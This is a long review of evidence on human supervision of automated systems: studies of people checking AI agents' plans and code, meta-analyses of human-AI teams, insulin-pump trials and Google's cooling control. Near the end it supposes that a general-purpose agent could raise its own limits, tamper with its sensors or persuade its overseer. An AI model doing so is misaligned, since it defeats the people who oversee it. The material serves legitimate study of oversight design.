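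Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new interface, which is two more correct judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the gain came entirely from rejecting two fewer correct answers. When people spotted an error, they did so faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The interface showed a green check mark for every requirement the agent assessed as met, even when that assessment was wrong, which may have reassured people. In an earlier study by the same team, participants often defended a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process had been reasonable.

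*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 people who supervised a coding agent. Each person completed six Python tasks. In two the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible check, and in two it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants readily noticed the visible failures but repaired only 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better sign than confidence of whether they had repaired the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they repaired it and 5.8 minutes on the others. Advanced programmers repaired 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no difference.

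A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They repaired 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after one, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Feedback may have helped more. The repair rate rose from 28% to 51% after participants saw how their first three solutions had performed, although practice could explain part of the rise.

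All 71 hidden defects would have remained without a supervisor, so these people improved on the agent's work. However, the experiment did not measure how well they would have programmed alone.

### The pooled evidence

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Most of the AI systems were predictive models that gave advice. In October 2026, the same researchers repeated the review for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find, read and code the papers.

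Both reviews express results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores:

*g* = *J* × (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation,

where *J* is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. Suppose unaided people average 60 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. Ignoring the small correction, a *g* of 0.53 means that people with AI average 65.3. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI then does better than about 70% of unaided people. Dividing by the spread makes it possible to pool a test of accuracy with a test of speed. But a given *g* does not correspond to a fixed number of percentage points, and a gain in speed may matter less than an equal gain in accuracy.

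| | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Combination compared with the human alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Measurements behind that figure | 370 | 1,955 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Measurements behind that figure | 370 | 171 |

Brackets give 95% confidence intervals. In both reviews, combinations achieved augmentation but on average fell short of synergy. The reviews share almost no studies, which makes the pattern more credible. The intervals for −0.23 and −0.35 overlap a good deal, so the figures do not show that generative AI has made the shortfall worse.

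The update's synergy figure is based on far fewer experiments than its augmentation figure, because only 54 of the 451 tested the AI alone. Those experiments may be unusual in other ways. Eight of them were outliers, and leaving them out reduces the shortfall to −0.20. The baseline is also slightly too high, because choosing the higher of two measured averages favours whichever party was lucky in that sample, especially when the two are close. This bias probably explains at most a small part of the shortfall.

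### Relative ability, divided work and explanations

The average of −0.23 combines widely differing results. When the human was better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = +0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%.

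In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well also know when to overrule the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding which of the AI's judgments to reject. If they are right, better AI will make synergy rarer in tasks where a person makes the final decision, as happened in advanced chess.

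The 2024 review also found losses in tasks where people chose among fixed options (−0.27) and a possible gain in tasks where they created something (+0.19). The estimated gain comes from 34 measurements, and the true gain could be zero.

In the update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations improved more on unaided humans when the AI was better at the task than the human. Combinations also did better, on both measures, when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task. People gained more over working alone when the AI explained its answers. The 2024 review had found no significant effect from explanations or from dividing the work, but only three of its experiments had assigned separate parts of a task in advance.

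These comparisons do not show what causes synergy, because nobody randomly assigned experiments to include explanations or divide work. Studies with explanations may also have recruited more motivated participants. The update found that paid online workers benefited less from AI than other people did, so a difference in recruitment could look like an effect of explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues examined each factor separately, so their analysis cannot separate these effects. They also did not correct for the number of factors they tested, and when many factors are tested, a few will usually seem to matter by chance. The link between divided work and synergy (*p* = 0.031) could lose statistical significance after such a correction.

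The automated method adds uncertainty. The pipeline searched 15,495 records and accepted 420 papers, and a paper that an agent wrongly rejects never reaches the later stages. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. An agent built on another company's model checked a further 30, agreeing with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers. It found no wrong numbers among the extracted results, but a sample of 30 can't rule out errors in up to about 10% of papers. Different models may also make the same mistakes. The update includes only peer-reviewed papers in English. Reported gains over unaided humans were larger in small experiments than in big ones, which may mean that some small studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

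### When a person can add anything

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive the conditions for synergy from counts of who was right. Suppose the final decision never departs from an answer that the person and the AI share. The combination can then differ from the AI only where the two disagree, so

accuracy of the combination − accuracy of the AI = rescues − spoils.

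In a rescue, the AI is wrong and the final decision correctly follows the person. In a spoil, the AI is right and the final decision wrongly follows the person. The same equation with the AI and the person swapped compares the combination with the person. Synergy requires the combination to be more accurate than both the AI alone and the person alone, so if the AI is more accurate than the person, the combination only has to beat the AI.

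Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and a person in 70. How much the person can add depends on how often they are right in the 20 cases the AI gets wrong.

| | AI's errors all shared by the person | Errors independent | No shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the person is right | 0 | 14 | 20 |
| Only the AI is right | 10 | 24 | 30 |
| Best possible combination | 80 | 94 | 100 |
| Disagreements to settle correctly to beat the AI | impossible | more than 63% | more than 60% |

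In the first column, the person cannot improve the total, however carefully they check. In the second, there are 14 possible rescues and 24 possible spoils. A person who settled disagreements by tossing a coin would make 7 rescues and 12 spoils, bringing the total down to 75. One who settled 70% of them correctly would reach about 83. Synergy is therefore possible when the person and the machine make different errors, but the person still has to know which of them is right. Their errors are most likely to differ when the person has information that the machine lacks, as when someone tells an insulin pump about a coming meal.

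Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven sets of medical decisions in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice (simulated in five of the seven) and then decided. Three sets showed synergy, and in all three the clinicians had been at least slightly more accurate than the AI. The AI had been more accurate in the other four.

The paper calls this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but its counts suggest a different explanation. In the four studies without synergy, clinicians kept a wrong answer in 1,339 of the 2,016 cases where only the AI was right, and gave up a correct answer in 169 of the 1,188 cases where only they were right. These clinicians lost accuracy mainly by ignoring good advice. They had formed an opinion before seeing the AI's, whereas the participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* saw the agent's plan first and trusted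 it too much. The studies differ in many other ways, but asking for the person's judgment first may replace too much trust in the AI with too little.

Reliable confidence scores can help people decide between their own answer and an AI's. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked 110 people which colour of dot was most common in a brief animation. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer and its stated confidence, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different AI advisers, so the results show cause. Four of the advisers were right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. People's final answers were right 67% of the time when the confidence scores were useless, about the same as the AI alone, and 78% of the time when the scores were nearly perfect. People also reached 78% with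 a fifth adviser that was right only 55% of the time but had nearly perfect confidence scores.

Many of the displayed scores may have been uninformative, which could explain why the 2024 review found no overall benefit from displaying confidence. The dot task was unusually favourable because participants learned the correct answer after each of 100 trials. In Li and Steyvers's model, a person who performs at chance should always follow the AI and adds nothing, whatever the display shows.

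### Reasons to keep a supervisor who lowers the average

There are reasons to involve people besides average performance. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that supervision may be worthwhile if it prevents rare but very harmful errors, and that law or ethics may rule out full automation. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, 2 of them disastrous, and adding a supervisor raises the total to 70 but reduces the disastrous ones to 1. Accuracy falls from 95% to 93%, but the supervisor is still worth having if a disaster does more harm than 21 ordinary errors.

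The experiments provide little evidence about such cases. Many experiments in the 2024 review measured overall accuracy, which counts disastrous and trivial errors equally. *Plan-Then-Execute* measured results, trust, confidence and workload, but it counted a missed currency trade the same as a badly timed alarm. Errors were also common. Half of the plans in that experiment were flawed, and two thirds of the coding tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* contained a defect. A reliable agent would give its supervisor much less reason to stay alert. Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands came closer to measuring protection against serious harm, and the testers approved most of those commands.

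Legitimacy is a separate argument for human oversight, and none of these experiments measured it. Baum, Kiener and colleagues argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that someone should be answerable for what an agent does, even if they are not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. People's low accuracy at spotting errors does not refute the legitimacy argument, but it affects what kind of oversight makes sense. A person who cannot detect an agent's mistakes would take the blame without having much control.

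Baum and colleagues therefore want more of the oversight to happen before the agent starts. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's email, dozens of messages an hour. Approving every reply would defeat the purpose of the agent, and an occasional review would come too late to stop a confidential result from leaking. They propose instead that the leader write rules, values and conditions for handing a message back, then inspect the agent's records and revise the rules. This requires less constant attention than approving actions, but it has not been tested against the alternatives. It also depends on the agent applying the rules as the leader meant them. The people who damaged correct alarm plans show how easily written instructions can go wrong when their author cannot see how the agent will interpret them.

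## Automated insulin delivery

People who wear automated insulin pumps usually have less to do than people who edit an agent's plan. For example, they tell the pump when they are about to eat lunch, and it calculates most of the other doses. Manufacturers have sold these hybrid systems since 2016, and randomized trials have compared them with both less automated and more automated systems.

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to inject it or wear a pump that delivers it under the skin. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which over years damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves, while too much can lower glucose enough within hours to cause a seizure or loss of consciousness. Every dose depends on a forecast, because insulin acts slowly. *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (Templer, 2022) reports that rapid-acting insulin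 takes 10 to 15 minutes to start working and 40 to 60 minutes to reach its full effect, and can keep working for 4 to 6 hours. A dose at noon therefore has to suit both lunch and a walk home at two. Insulin can't be removed once it has been delivered, though a person who has received too much can eat sugar to raise their glucose.

Trials usually measure success as time in range, the share of the day when a sensor under the skin reads glucose between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L. One percentage point is about 14 minutes a day. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* (Edris, Mohamad and colleagues, 2026) cites international targets for children of more than 70% of the day in range and less than 4% below it.

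### Four steps of automation

| Step | What the device decides | What the person decides about doses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor-guided pump | Nothing; it delivers a preset background rate | Everything, after looking at the sensor readings |
| Forecast-based suspend | When to pause the background insulin | Meal doses and extra doses for high glucose |
| Hybrid closed loop | The background rate and most corrections | When to announce a meal, and usually how big it is |
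| Fully automatic | All doses, including those for meals | Nothing in the ordinary course of a day |

The sensor-guided pump is an advisory design, but forecast-based suspension is a veto design. It lets the pump deliver insulin by default and blocks delivery when the software forecasts low glucose, for example within the next 30 minutes. The first pumps that could stop by themselves, sold from 2009, did so only after glucose had fallen below a threshold. Medtronic, an American device maker, added forecasting in 2015. Forecasting helps because insulin already under the skin keeps working after the pump stops.

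A suspend system can only withhold insulin, so it cannot help when glucose is high, and pausing for too long would cause harm. A hybrid system can increase or reduce insulin, which makes it an agent with a goal. The person provides information that the sensor lacks, most importantly that a meal is coming, and the pump uses this to set a meal dose.

The term "fully closed loop" has no agreed meaning. Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026) note in *Fully closed-loop systems* that some specialists use it for any system that works without meal announcements, while others reserve it for one that needs no input at all. Most trials of full automation have removed only the meal announcements, so participants might still tell the system about exercise.

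### How the controller chooses a dose

Most commercial hybrids use model predictive control, with a mathematical model of how the wearer's glucose responds to insulin and food. The controller looks for the series of doses with the lowest cost. Many manufacturers keep their algorithms secret, but a simple version of the cost is

Σ (*G* − *T*)² + λ Σ *u*², with every dose *u* between 0 and *u*_max,

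where *G* is the forecast glucose at each future step, *T* is the target, *u* is the insulin given at each step, and λ sets how strongly the controller avoids using insulin. The pump delivers only the first dose of the best series before the controller measures again.

Suppose the controller forecasts a glucose of 11 mmol/L, the target is 6, and each unit of insulin would lower the forecast by 2.5. Without the penalty on insulin, the best dose is (11 − 6) / 2.5 = 2 units. With λ at 2, it is about 1.5. If *u*_max is 0.8, the pump gives only 0.8 units in either case, which lowers the forecast to 9. At the next step the controller measures glucose again. If nothing has changed, the best dose without the penalty is 1.2 units, and the pump again gives 0.8. If the wearer has started cycling and the new forecast is 6.5, the best dose is only 0.2 units. Had the pump given 2 units at the start, the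 forecast would now be 3.5, which is below the safe range.

The limit also protects against brief sensor errors. If the true forecast is 6 but a sensor error makes it look like 11, a dose of 2 units would bring glucose down to 1.0, which could kill. A dose of 0.8 units would bring it to 4.0, just inside the range. However, the limit applies to only one step at a time. If the error persists, the next forecast is 9 instead of 4.0, the pump gives another 0.8 units, and glucose falls toward 2.0. The system therefore needs further rules to protect against lasting errors.

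The squared distance penalizes low and high forecasts equally. With a target of 6, a forecast of 3 gets the same penalty as a forecast of 9, although 3 is an emergency and 9 is within range. Designers have to account for this difference by other means, such as the penalty on insulin, the dose limit or a separate rule that stops delivery. In their review, *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*, Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues (2026) report that most current hybrids use model predictive control, or combine predictive models with fixed safety rules. Most systems forecast 30 to 60 minutes ahead, but insulin keeps working for much longer, so the controller also has to track earlier doses.

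Because of the dose limit, the controller's small automatic doses cannot keep up with a large meal such as a plate of pasta. When the wearer announces the meal, the pump can give a large dose at once. The wearer is then both informing the controller about the meal and permitting a dose it would not give by itself.

Not every hybrid plans in this way. Kadiyala, Hovorka and Boughton (2024), in *Closed-loop systems*, list CamAPS FX, Control-IQ, DBLG1, iLet and Omnipod 5 as using model predictive control. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G and 780G use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which adds up three terms: how far glucose is from the target now, how far it has been from the target over time, and how fast it is changing. The last term works as a rough forecast, but the controller does not compare the results of different doses. The MD-Logic system uses a third method, fuzzy logic, which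 applies rules that imitate an experienced diabetes doctor.

### What suspending adds, and what dosing adds

Many trials compare a hybrid with people's previous treatment, which might be injections. These comparisons cannot separate the benefits of the sensor, the pump, the forecast and the automatic doses. A few trials compared systems one step apart. All of those in the table were crossover trials, in which the same people used each system in turn. The table gives changes in percentage points of the day.

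| Participants | Time on each system | Hybrid against suspend: in range | Hybrid against suspend: low glucose | Suspend against sensor-guided pump: in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 children aged 2–6 | 8 weeks | +6 | −0.3 (not significant) | +2 |
| 20 children aged 7–14 | 8 weeks | +14 | −0.4 (not significant) | +1 |
| 59 people aged 7–80 | 4 weeks | +12.5 | −0.4 | – |
| 82 adults aged 65 or over | 12 weeks | +7.9 | −0.1 (not significant) | +1.0 |

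The first two rows come from one trial of 38 children, which von dem Berge, Remus and colleagues (2022) describe in *In‐home use of a hybrid closed loop achieves time‐in‐range targets in preschoolers*. The last column shows the differences between the published gains. These differences are rough for the children because they spent only two weeks on the sensor-guided pump. No child had severe hypoglycaemia. The trial was small, took place at one German centre and had a research grant from Medtronic, but the other two trials, which Kadiyala and colleagues summarize, show the same pattern.

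The trial in older adults separates the two functions most clearly, because its participants already spent more than 1.5% of their time with low glucose. The hybrid reduced that time by 1.1 percentage points compared with the sensor-guided pump, but by only 0.1 points compared with the suspend system. The veto alone therefore provided nearly all of the protection against lows, and the automatic doses added nearly all of the extra time in range without reducing that protection.

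A suspend system can only withhold insulin, so it cannot reduce time above the target range. It therefore adds little time in range, since most out-of-range time is above it. Even on hybrid closed-loop systems, children and teenagers spend about 31% of the day above the range and 4% below, according to a meta-analysis of 37 trials by Di Molfetta, Di Gioia and colleagues (2025), *Glycaemic control and variability with different commercially available hybrid closed loop systems*.

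Better forecasting probably doesn't explain the children's gain, because the suspend system in that trial acted on a forecast, while Medtronic's hybrid used PID control. The main change was that the hybrid could add insulin as well as withhold it.

The 37 trials in the meta-analysis lasted between 4 and 104 weeks and put 2,228 people on a hybrid. Average time in range at the end was 64.1% in trials with a mean age under 18 and 70.8% in the others. These figures do not show how much the hybrid improved time in range, because Di Molfetta and colleagues left out the control groups. Figures without controls can also mislead about a controller's safety. In the trials with younger participants, users of CamAPS FX spent 9.1% of their time with low glucose, far more than users of other systems. However, in two controlled trials of its algorithm in children, time with low glucose was only 0.1 and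 0.5 percentage points higher than with the comparison treatment, and neither difference was significant.

Di Molfetta and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which hybrid systems added 10.9 percentage points of time in range, or about 2.6 hours a day, compared with treatments that ranged from injections to suspend systems. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a 2026 review, cites a meta-analysis of 65 trials and 3,623 people that found a gain of 11.7 points. Trial volunteers tend to be motivated and get extra support, but Kadiyala and colleagues report a gain of about 10 points among more than 170,000 people in everyday use, compared with the same people's results before they had a hybrid system.

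Severe lows, in which a person needs someone else's help, matter more than minutes spent slightly below the range, but they are too rare for most trials to measure. In a six-month trial with 133 children and teenagers, there were four severe lows with the hybrid and three without. Galeano and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of five trials in 482 older adults that found an 84% lower risk of severe lows with automated systems. With so few people, that estimate probably depends on a small number of events. The trials give good evidence that hybrids increase time in range without causing more lows, but weaker evidence that they prevent severe lows.

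### How exact a meal announcement has to be

Most hybrid systems ask the wearer to count the grams of carbohydrate in each meal, which people find tiresome and do badly. *Simplified meal announcement study (SMASH) using hybrid closed-loop insulin delivery in youth* (Laesser, Piazza and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a rough estimate of meal size would be enough. The trial enrolled 46 people aged 12 to 20, of whom 43 finished. Participants used CamAPS FX for three months with exact counting and three months with four meal-size buttons. The medium button stood for the person's own average meal, and the others stood for a snack (25% of that), a small meal (50%) and a large meal (150%).

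Time in range was 69.9% with the buttons and 70.7% with counting. The estimated difference was −0.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.4 to +1.1. Laesser and colleagues had decided beforehand that a loss of less than 5 points would be acceptable, and the result is well within that margin. Median time with low glucose was 1.8% with the buttons and 1.9% with counting. The buttons led to slightly more insulin per day, 54.0 units compared with 51.7.

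However, the participants' exact counts were not very accurate. In a picture quiz at the start of the trial, they misjudged the carbohydrate in a dish by 23 grams on average, or about half, and mostly guessed too low. SMASH therefore compared a coarse estimate with an inaccurate one, and skilled counters might lose more by switching to coarse estimates. The controller also had a chance to correct either kind of error afterwards. CamAPS FX recalculates every 8 to 12 minutes, with a default glucose target of 5.8 mmol/L. If a meal dose is too small, glucose starts to rise and the controller adds insulin. If the dose is too large, the controller can reduce the background rate, as long as there is enough background insulin left to withhold.

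Galeano and colleagues list a similar crossover trial in 34 adults, who spent 80.5% of the time in the target glucose range with simplified meal announcements and 77.7% with precise ones. Users of the iLet system enter only a rough description of the meal instead of counting grams of carbohydrate.

### Leaving out the announcement

Even a rough announcement gives the controller advance notice of a meal. Without one, the controller can respond only once glucose rises, and the insulin it then gives reaches its full effect most of an hour later. Three trials in type 1 diabetes show how much omitting announcements worsens glucose control. Two of them used AndroidAPS, free software that people with diabetes and their families developed. It can respond to an unexplained glucose rise with a quick series of small doses. As of January 2026, no regulator had cleared a commercial system for use without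 meal announcements.

Pancreas4ALL was a trial of 16 teenagers at a residential camp. Each spent three days counting carbohydrates, three days giving a rough meal description and three days not announcing meals. Average time in range was 80% to 83% in all three conditions. Time below 3.0 mmol/L was 1.05% with exact counts and zero in the other two conditions. Lal and colleagues stress that this was a feasibility study, too small to detect differences. Results from three days at a camp are also weak evidence of how the system would perform over months at home.

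CLOSE-IT, also described by Lal and colleagues, followed adults in daily life. All of them announced meals for 12 weeks, then half stopped for another 12. In preliminary results, time in range at the end was 66% without announcements and 69% with them. After adjustment, it was 2.2 points lower without announcements, or about half an hour a day, with a confidence interval from 6.2 points lower to 1.7 points higher. The trial met its own criterion for showing that stopping was not unacceptably worse. It would have failed the stricter 5-point margin in SMASH, because the interval includes a loss of 6 points, or almost an hour and a half a day. CLOSE-IT also excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets.

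Commercial hybrid systems lose more time in range when users don't announce meals. *The CRUMB study* (Lo Presti, Scirè Calabrisotto and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 adolescents at home, who each ate six announced and six unannounced breakfasts with about 30 grams of carbohydrate. Over the next four hours, glucose was in range 82.9% of the time after announced breakfasts and 66.8% after unannounced ones, a difference of about 39 minutes per breakfast. The average peak was 10.1 mmol/L after announced breakfasts and 12.5 mmol/L after unannounced ones. After four hours, glucose was back near its starting level in both cases. This was a pilot study, and 30 grams of carbohydrate is a modest meal.

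Announcing meals also had a disadvantage in CRUMB, where glucose was low 2.5% of the time after announced breakfasts and 0.4% after unannounced ones. Pancreas4ALL found a difference in the same direction. In these systems, the person's input makes the agent more effective but also slightly more dangerous. The danger probably arises because an announcement triggers a large dose that nobody can withdraw, so any overestimate leads to low glucose. Without an announcement, the controller approaches the right dose in small steps.

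CRUMB also compared two controllers. Half of the adolescents used Medtronic's 780G, which has PID control, and half used Control-IQ, which has model predictive control. Two hours after an unannounced breakfast, glucose had risen by 3.1 mmol/L with the 780G and 4.8 mmol/L with Control-IQ. After announced plain carbohydrate breakfasts, the two performed alike. Model predictive control may do worse after unannounced meals because its forecasts assume that the wearer is not eating, while PID control reacts to the rise in glucose. The evidence for a real difference is weak, however. The adolescents already had their pumps and were not randomly assigned to them, and the two groups wore different sensors. The published *p*-values also suggest that the analysis counted every breakfast as an independent observation, although the 60 unannounced breakfasts on each device came from only ten people.

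Full automation has larger measured benefits in type 2 diabetes, but the trials compared it with a weaker alternative. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* (Kitsios and Trakatelli, 2026) describes two small crossover trials of the Cambridge group's fully automatic system, which requires no meal announcements. The system raised time in range from 37.7% to 52.8% over 20 days in 26 adults on dialysis, and from 32.3% to 66.3% over eight weeks in 28 other adults. Low glucose did not increase in either trial. In the comparison periods, people dosed as usual and could not see their sensor readings, so the gain reflects both access to the readings and the automation.

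Together, the trials in type 1 diabetes cover the three arrangements needed for a fair test of a hybrid: a person with glucose readings, automation without the person's meal information, and the two combined. Hybrids clearly beat the person alone. Whether they beat the automation alone depends on the software. Their advantage was large after breakfast for the commercial systems in CRUMB, but small or possibly absent for AndroidAPS in CLOSE-IT. This fits the pooled finding that combinations of people and AI do better when each handles a different part of the task, since the person knows about the meal and the controller can adjust the dose all night.

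Hybrids help most at night, because meals and physical activity disturb control during the day even when a hybrid is running. *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes* (2018) reports a 12-week trial with 86 people in which the hybrid added 10.8 percentage points of time in range compared with a sensor-guided pump, with larger benefits overnight.

### When the system stops working

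Even with a system that needs no meal announcements, the wearer still has to manage exercise, which can lower glucose quickly, and illness, which can change how much insulin the body needs. The wearer also replaces the sensor and the infusion set, the small tube through which insulin enters the skin, and keeps the devices close enough to communicate. Lal and colleagues describe a progression, from the user's perspective, in which dealing with equipment failure is the last job to remain.

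If the sensor fails, the controller has no glucose readings to act on, which is worst during a meal, when glucose is changing fast. Some commercial systems also switch to a limited or manual mode after prolonged high glucose. The wearer must then return to dosing from experience, perhaps after months in which the controller corrected for misjudged meals. The young people in SMASH typically underestimated their food, so dosing by hand from the same estimates would tend to leave their glucose high.

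A blocked or detached infusion set causes a more dangerous failure. Glucose rises and the controller increases the dose, but the insulin does not reach the body even though the pump keeps running. Pumps hold only rapid-acting insulin, so within hours the body has almost none left and can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. In the ten trials that Edris and colleagues reviewed, investigators traced the cases of ketoacidosis to infusion-set failure or to people not using the device as instructed, and none to the algorithm's decisions. An upper limit on doses does not protect against this failure, because the danger is too little insulin. The wearer has to notice that the glucose is not responding and replace the set.

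These failures are fairly common in small children. In a 13-week trial with 102 children aged 2 to 5, 60% of those using the hybrid had an adverse event, compared with 32% of those without it, mostly because infusion-set problems led to high glucose. Some of the comparison group used injections and so had no infusion set, which means part of the difference comes from using any pump. The hybrid still raised time in range by 12.4 percentage points, the largest gain in the ten trials that used time in range as their main measure.

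People also turn the automation off. Templer cites a study in which 33% of MiniMed 670G users had abandoned its automatic mode within a year, most often because of sensor problems, trouble getting supplies or fear of low blood sugar. In the six-month trial with 133 children and teenagers, essentially the same Cambridge algorithm ran on two sets of hardware. The typical user had automatic dosing on 40% of the time with the first set and 93% with the second, and the difference came from how easy the hardware was to use day to day. Kadiyala and colleagues report that most later systems run automatically 90% to 99% of the time in everyday use.

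The time-in-range results generally include these interruptions, since trials count a person's whole day and not only the hours when the controller was running. The results are therefore a fair measure of the person, pump and software together. Counting the whole day also makes some safety results hard to attribute. In the dialysis trial, for example, one person had a severe episode of low blood glucose during the automated period, but while the algorithm was not running.

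### Limits of the comparison with general-purpose AI

Automated insulin delivery has far more evidence behind it than any guardrail for software agents, but much of its success depends on features of the task. The controller regulates one quantity, blood glucose, which a sensor measures every few minutes. Doctors roughly agree on what the level should be and can say in advance which levels are harmful. A software agent asked to "organize the project files" has no comparable quantity to regulate.

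The pump also has only one kind of action, and its harm grows with the dose, so a dose limit works. Giving 0.8 units instead of 2 reduces the harm if the forecast is wrong, and the controller can give the rest later. Many of a software agent's actions cannot be scaled down this way. For example, there is no smaller version of a command that deletes a shared branch that would test the forecast safely.

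A controller that recalculates every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and the results of each appear within hours. Engineers can list everything the pump can do, and the wearer's body is not an adversary. The controller cannot raise its own dose limit, tamper with the sensor or persuade the wearer to take a larger dose. A capable general-purpose agent might do the equivalent of all three, and the insulin trials don't show how to prevent this.

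Parts of the design, such as an upper limit that applies whatever the forecast, could still be useful elsewhere. Such a limit is easy to check and suits any action that comes in amounts, such as spending money. For example, a company could let an agent spend at most £50 an hour, so that a bad forecast about a purchase would cost little before someone noticed. But the spending limit would not stop the agent from emailing a confidential file to a stranger.

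## Cooling data centres, from advice to direct control

Like an insulin pump, a data centre's cooling controller regulates a few quantities that sensors measure every few minutes. Google's data centres are a rare case of one company moving from an advisory design to direct control. Google first used forecasts to advise the people who ran its cooling equipment, and later let software apply the settings itself.

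Servers turn electricity into heat. Pumps, chillers (large refrigeration machines) and cooling towers carry it away. Operators choose setpoints, targets such as a water temperature, and simple controllers run the equipment to meet them. The cheapest combination of setpoints changes with the weather and the computing load. Cooling accounts for 30% to 40% of a typical data centre's energy use, according to *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025).

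### Forecasts for the operators

The usual measure of efficiency is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. At a PUE of 1.1, cooling and other overheads use 10% as much energy as the computers. Gao (2014), in *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization*, trained a neural network on Google's operating records. The network only predicted PUE, with an average error of 0.004. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that researchers rarely measure the savings such forecasts lead to.

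*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind then used forecasts to recommend settings. One group of networks predicted the average future PUE. Two other groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the recommended settings would stay within operating limits. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out.

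Evans and Gao give the saving in cooling energy as "up to 40 percent" in one passage and as a consistent 40% in another. They tested the system at one live data centre and published a graph of a typical day, on which PUE falls sharply when the recommendations are turned on and jumps back when they are turned off. This is fairly good evidence that the recommended settings caused the fall, because weather and computing load seldom change so abruptly at those moments. But a single day is weak evidence of the average saving over a year. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that the 40% claim drew criticism for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. It attributes the criticism to a paper by Google's own researchers, *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018).

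The 40% cut also applies only to cooling. Evans and Gao equate it to a 15% cut in all overheads. At a PUE of 1.1, that would lower PUE to 1.085 and the site's total electricity use by about 1.4%. The 2014 network's average error was more than a quarter of that drop in PUE. An error of that size could lead a planner to favour the wrong settings, unless it shifted the predictions for all settings equally.

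### Why Google automated the settings

In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) report that the move to direct control began with feedback from operators. Operators had learned some new practices from the AI's recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment, but carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work.

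The operators complained about the labour involved, not the quality of the advice. A later version of the system, for ordinary buildings, chose twelve settings every five minutes, so someone copying them by hand would have to enter up to 3,456 values a day. This illustrates Branwen's bottleneck argument, although the only evidence about the operators' workload is Google's summary of what they said.

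### One control cycle

Google's 2018 system takes a snapshot from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks forecast how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The software removes combinations that would break a safety limit or whose forecasts are too uncertain, then chooses the remaining combination with the lowest forecast energy use. The data centre's own control system checks the choice against separate limits before applying it.

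Gamble and Gao do not publish the algorithm, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning for that reason. However, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, give the details of the version for buildings, whose core they describe as similar. It uses ten networks that start from different random settings and receive the training data in different orders. The amount by which their forecasts disagree, measured as a standard deviation σ, serves as an estimate of uncertainty. The software keeps an action only if

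average forecast + ασ ≤ limit

for every measured quantity that has an upper limit, such as a temperature. From the remaining actions, it normally takes the one with the lowest average energy forecast plus ασ. Luo and colleagues set α to 1.

Suppose the air entering the servers must stay at or below 25°C and the planner compares four settings.

| Setting | Forecast power (kW) | Forecast temperature (°C) | Outcome |
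|---|---|---|---|
| A (no change) | 500 ± 5 | 23.0 ± 0.3 | Allowed, scores 505 |
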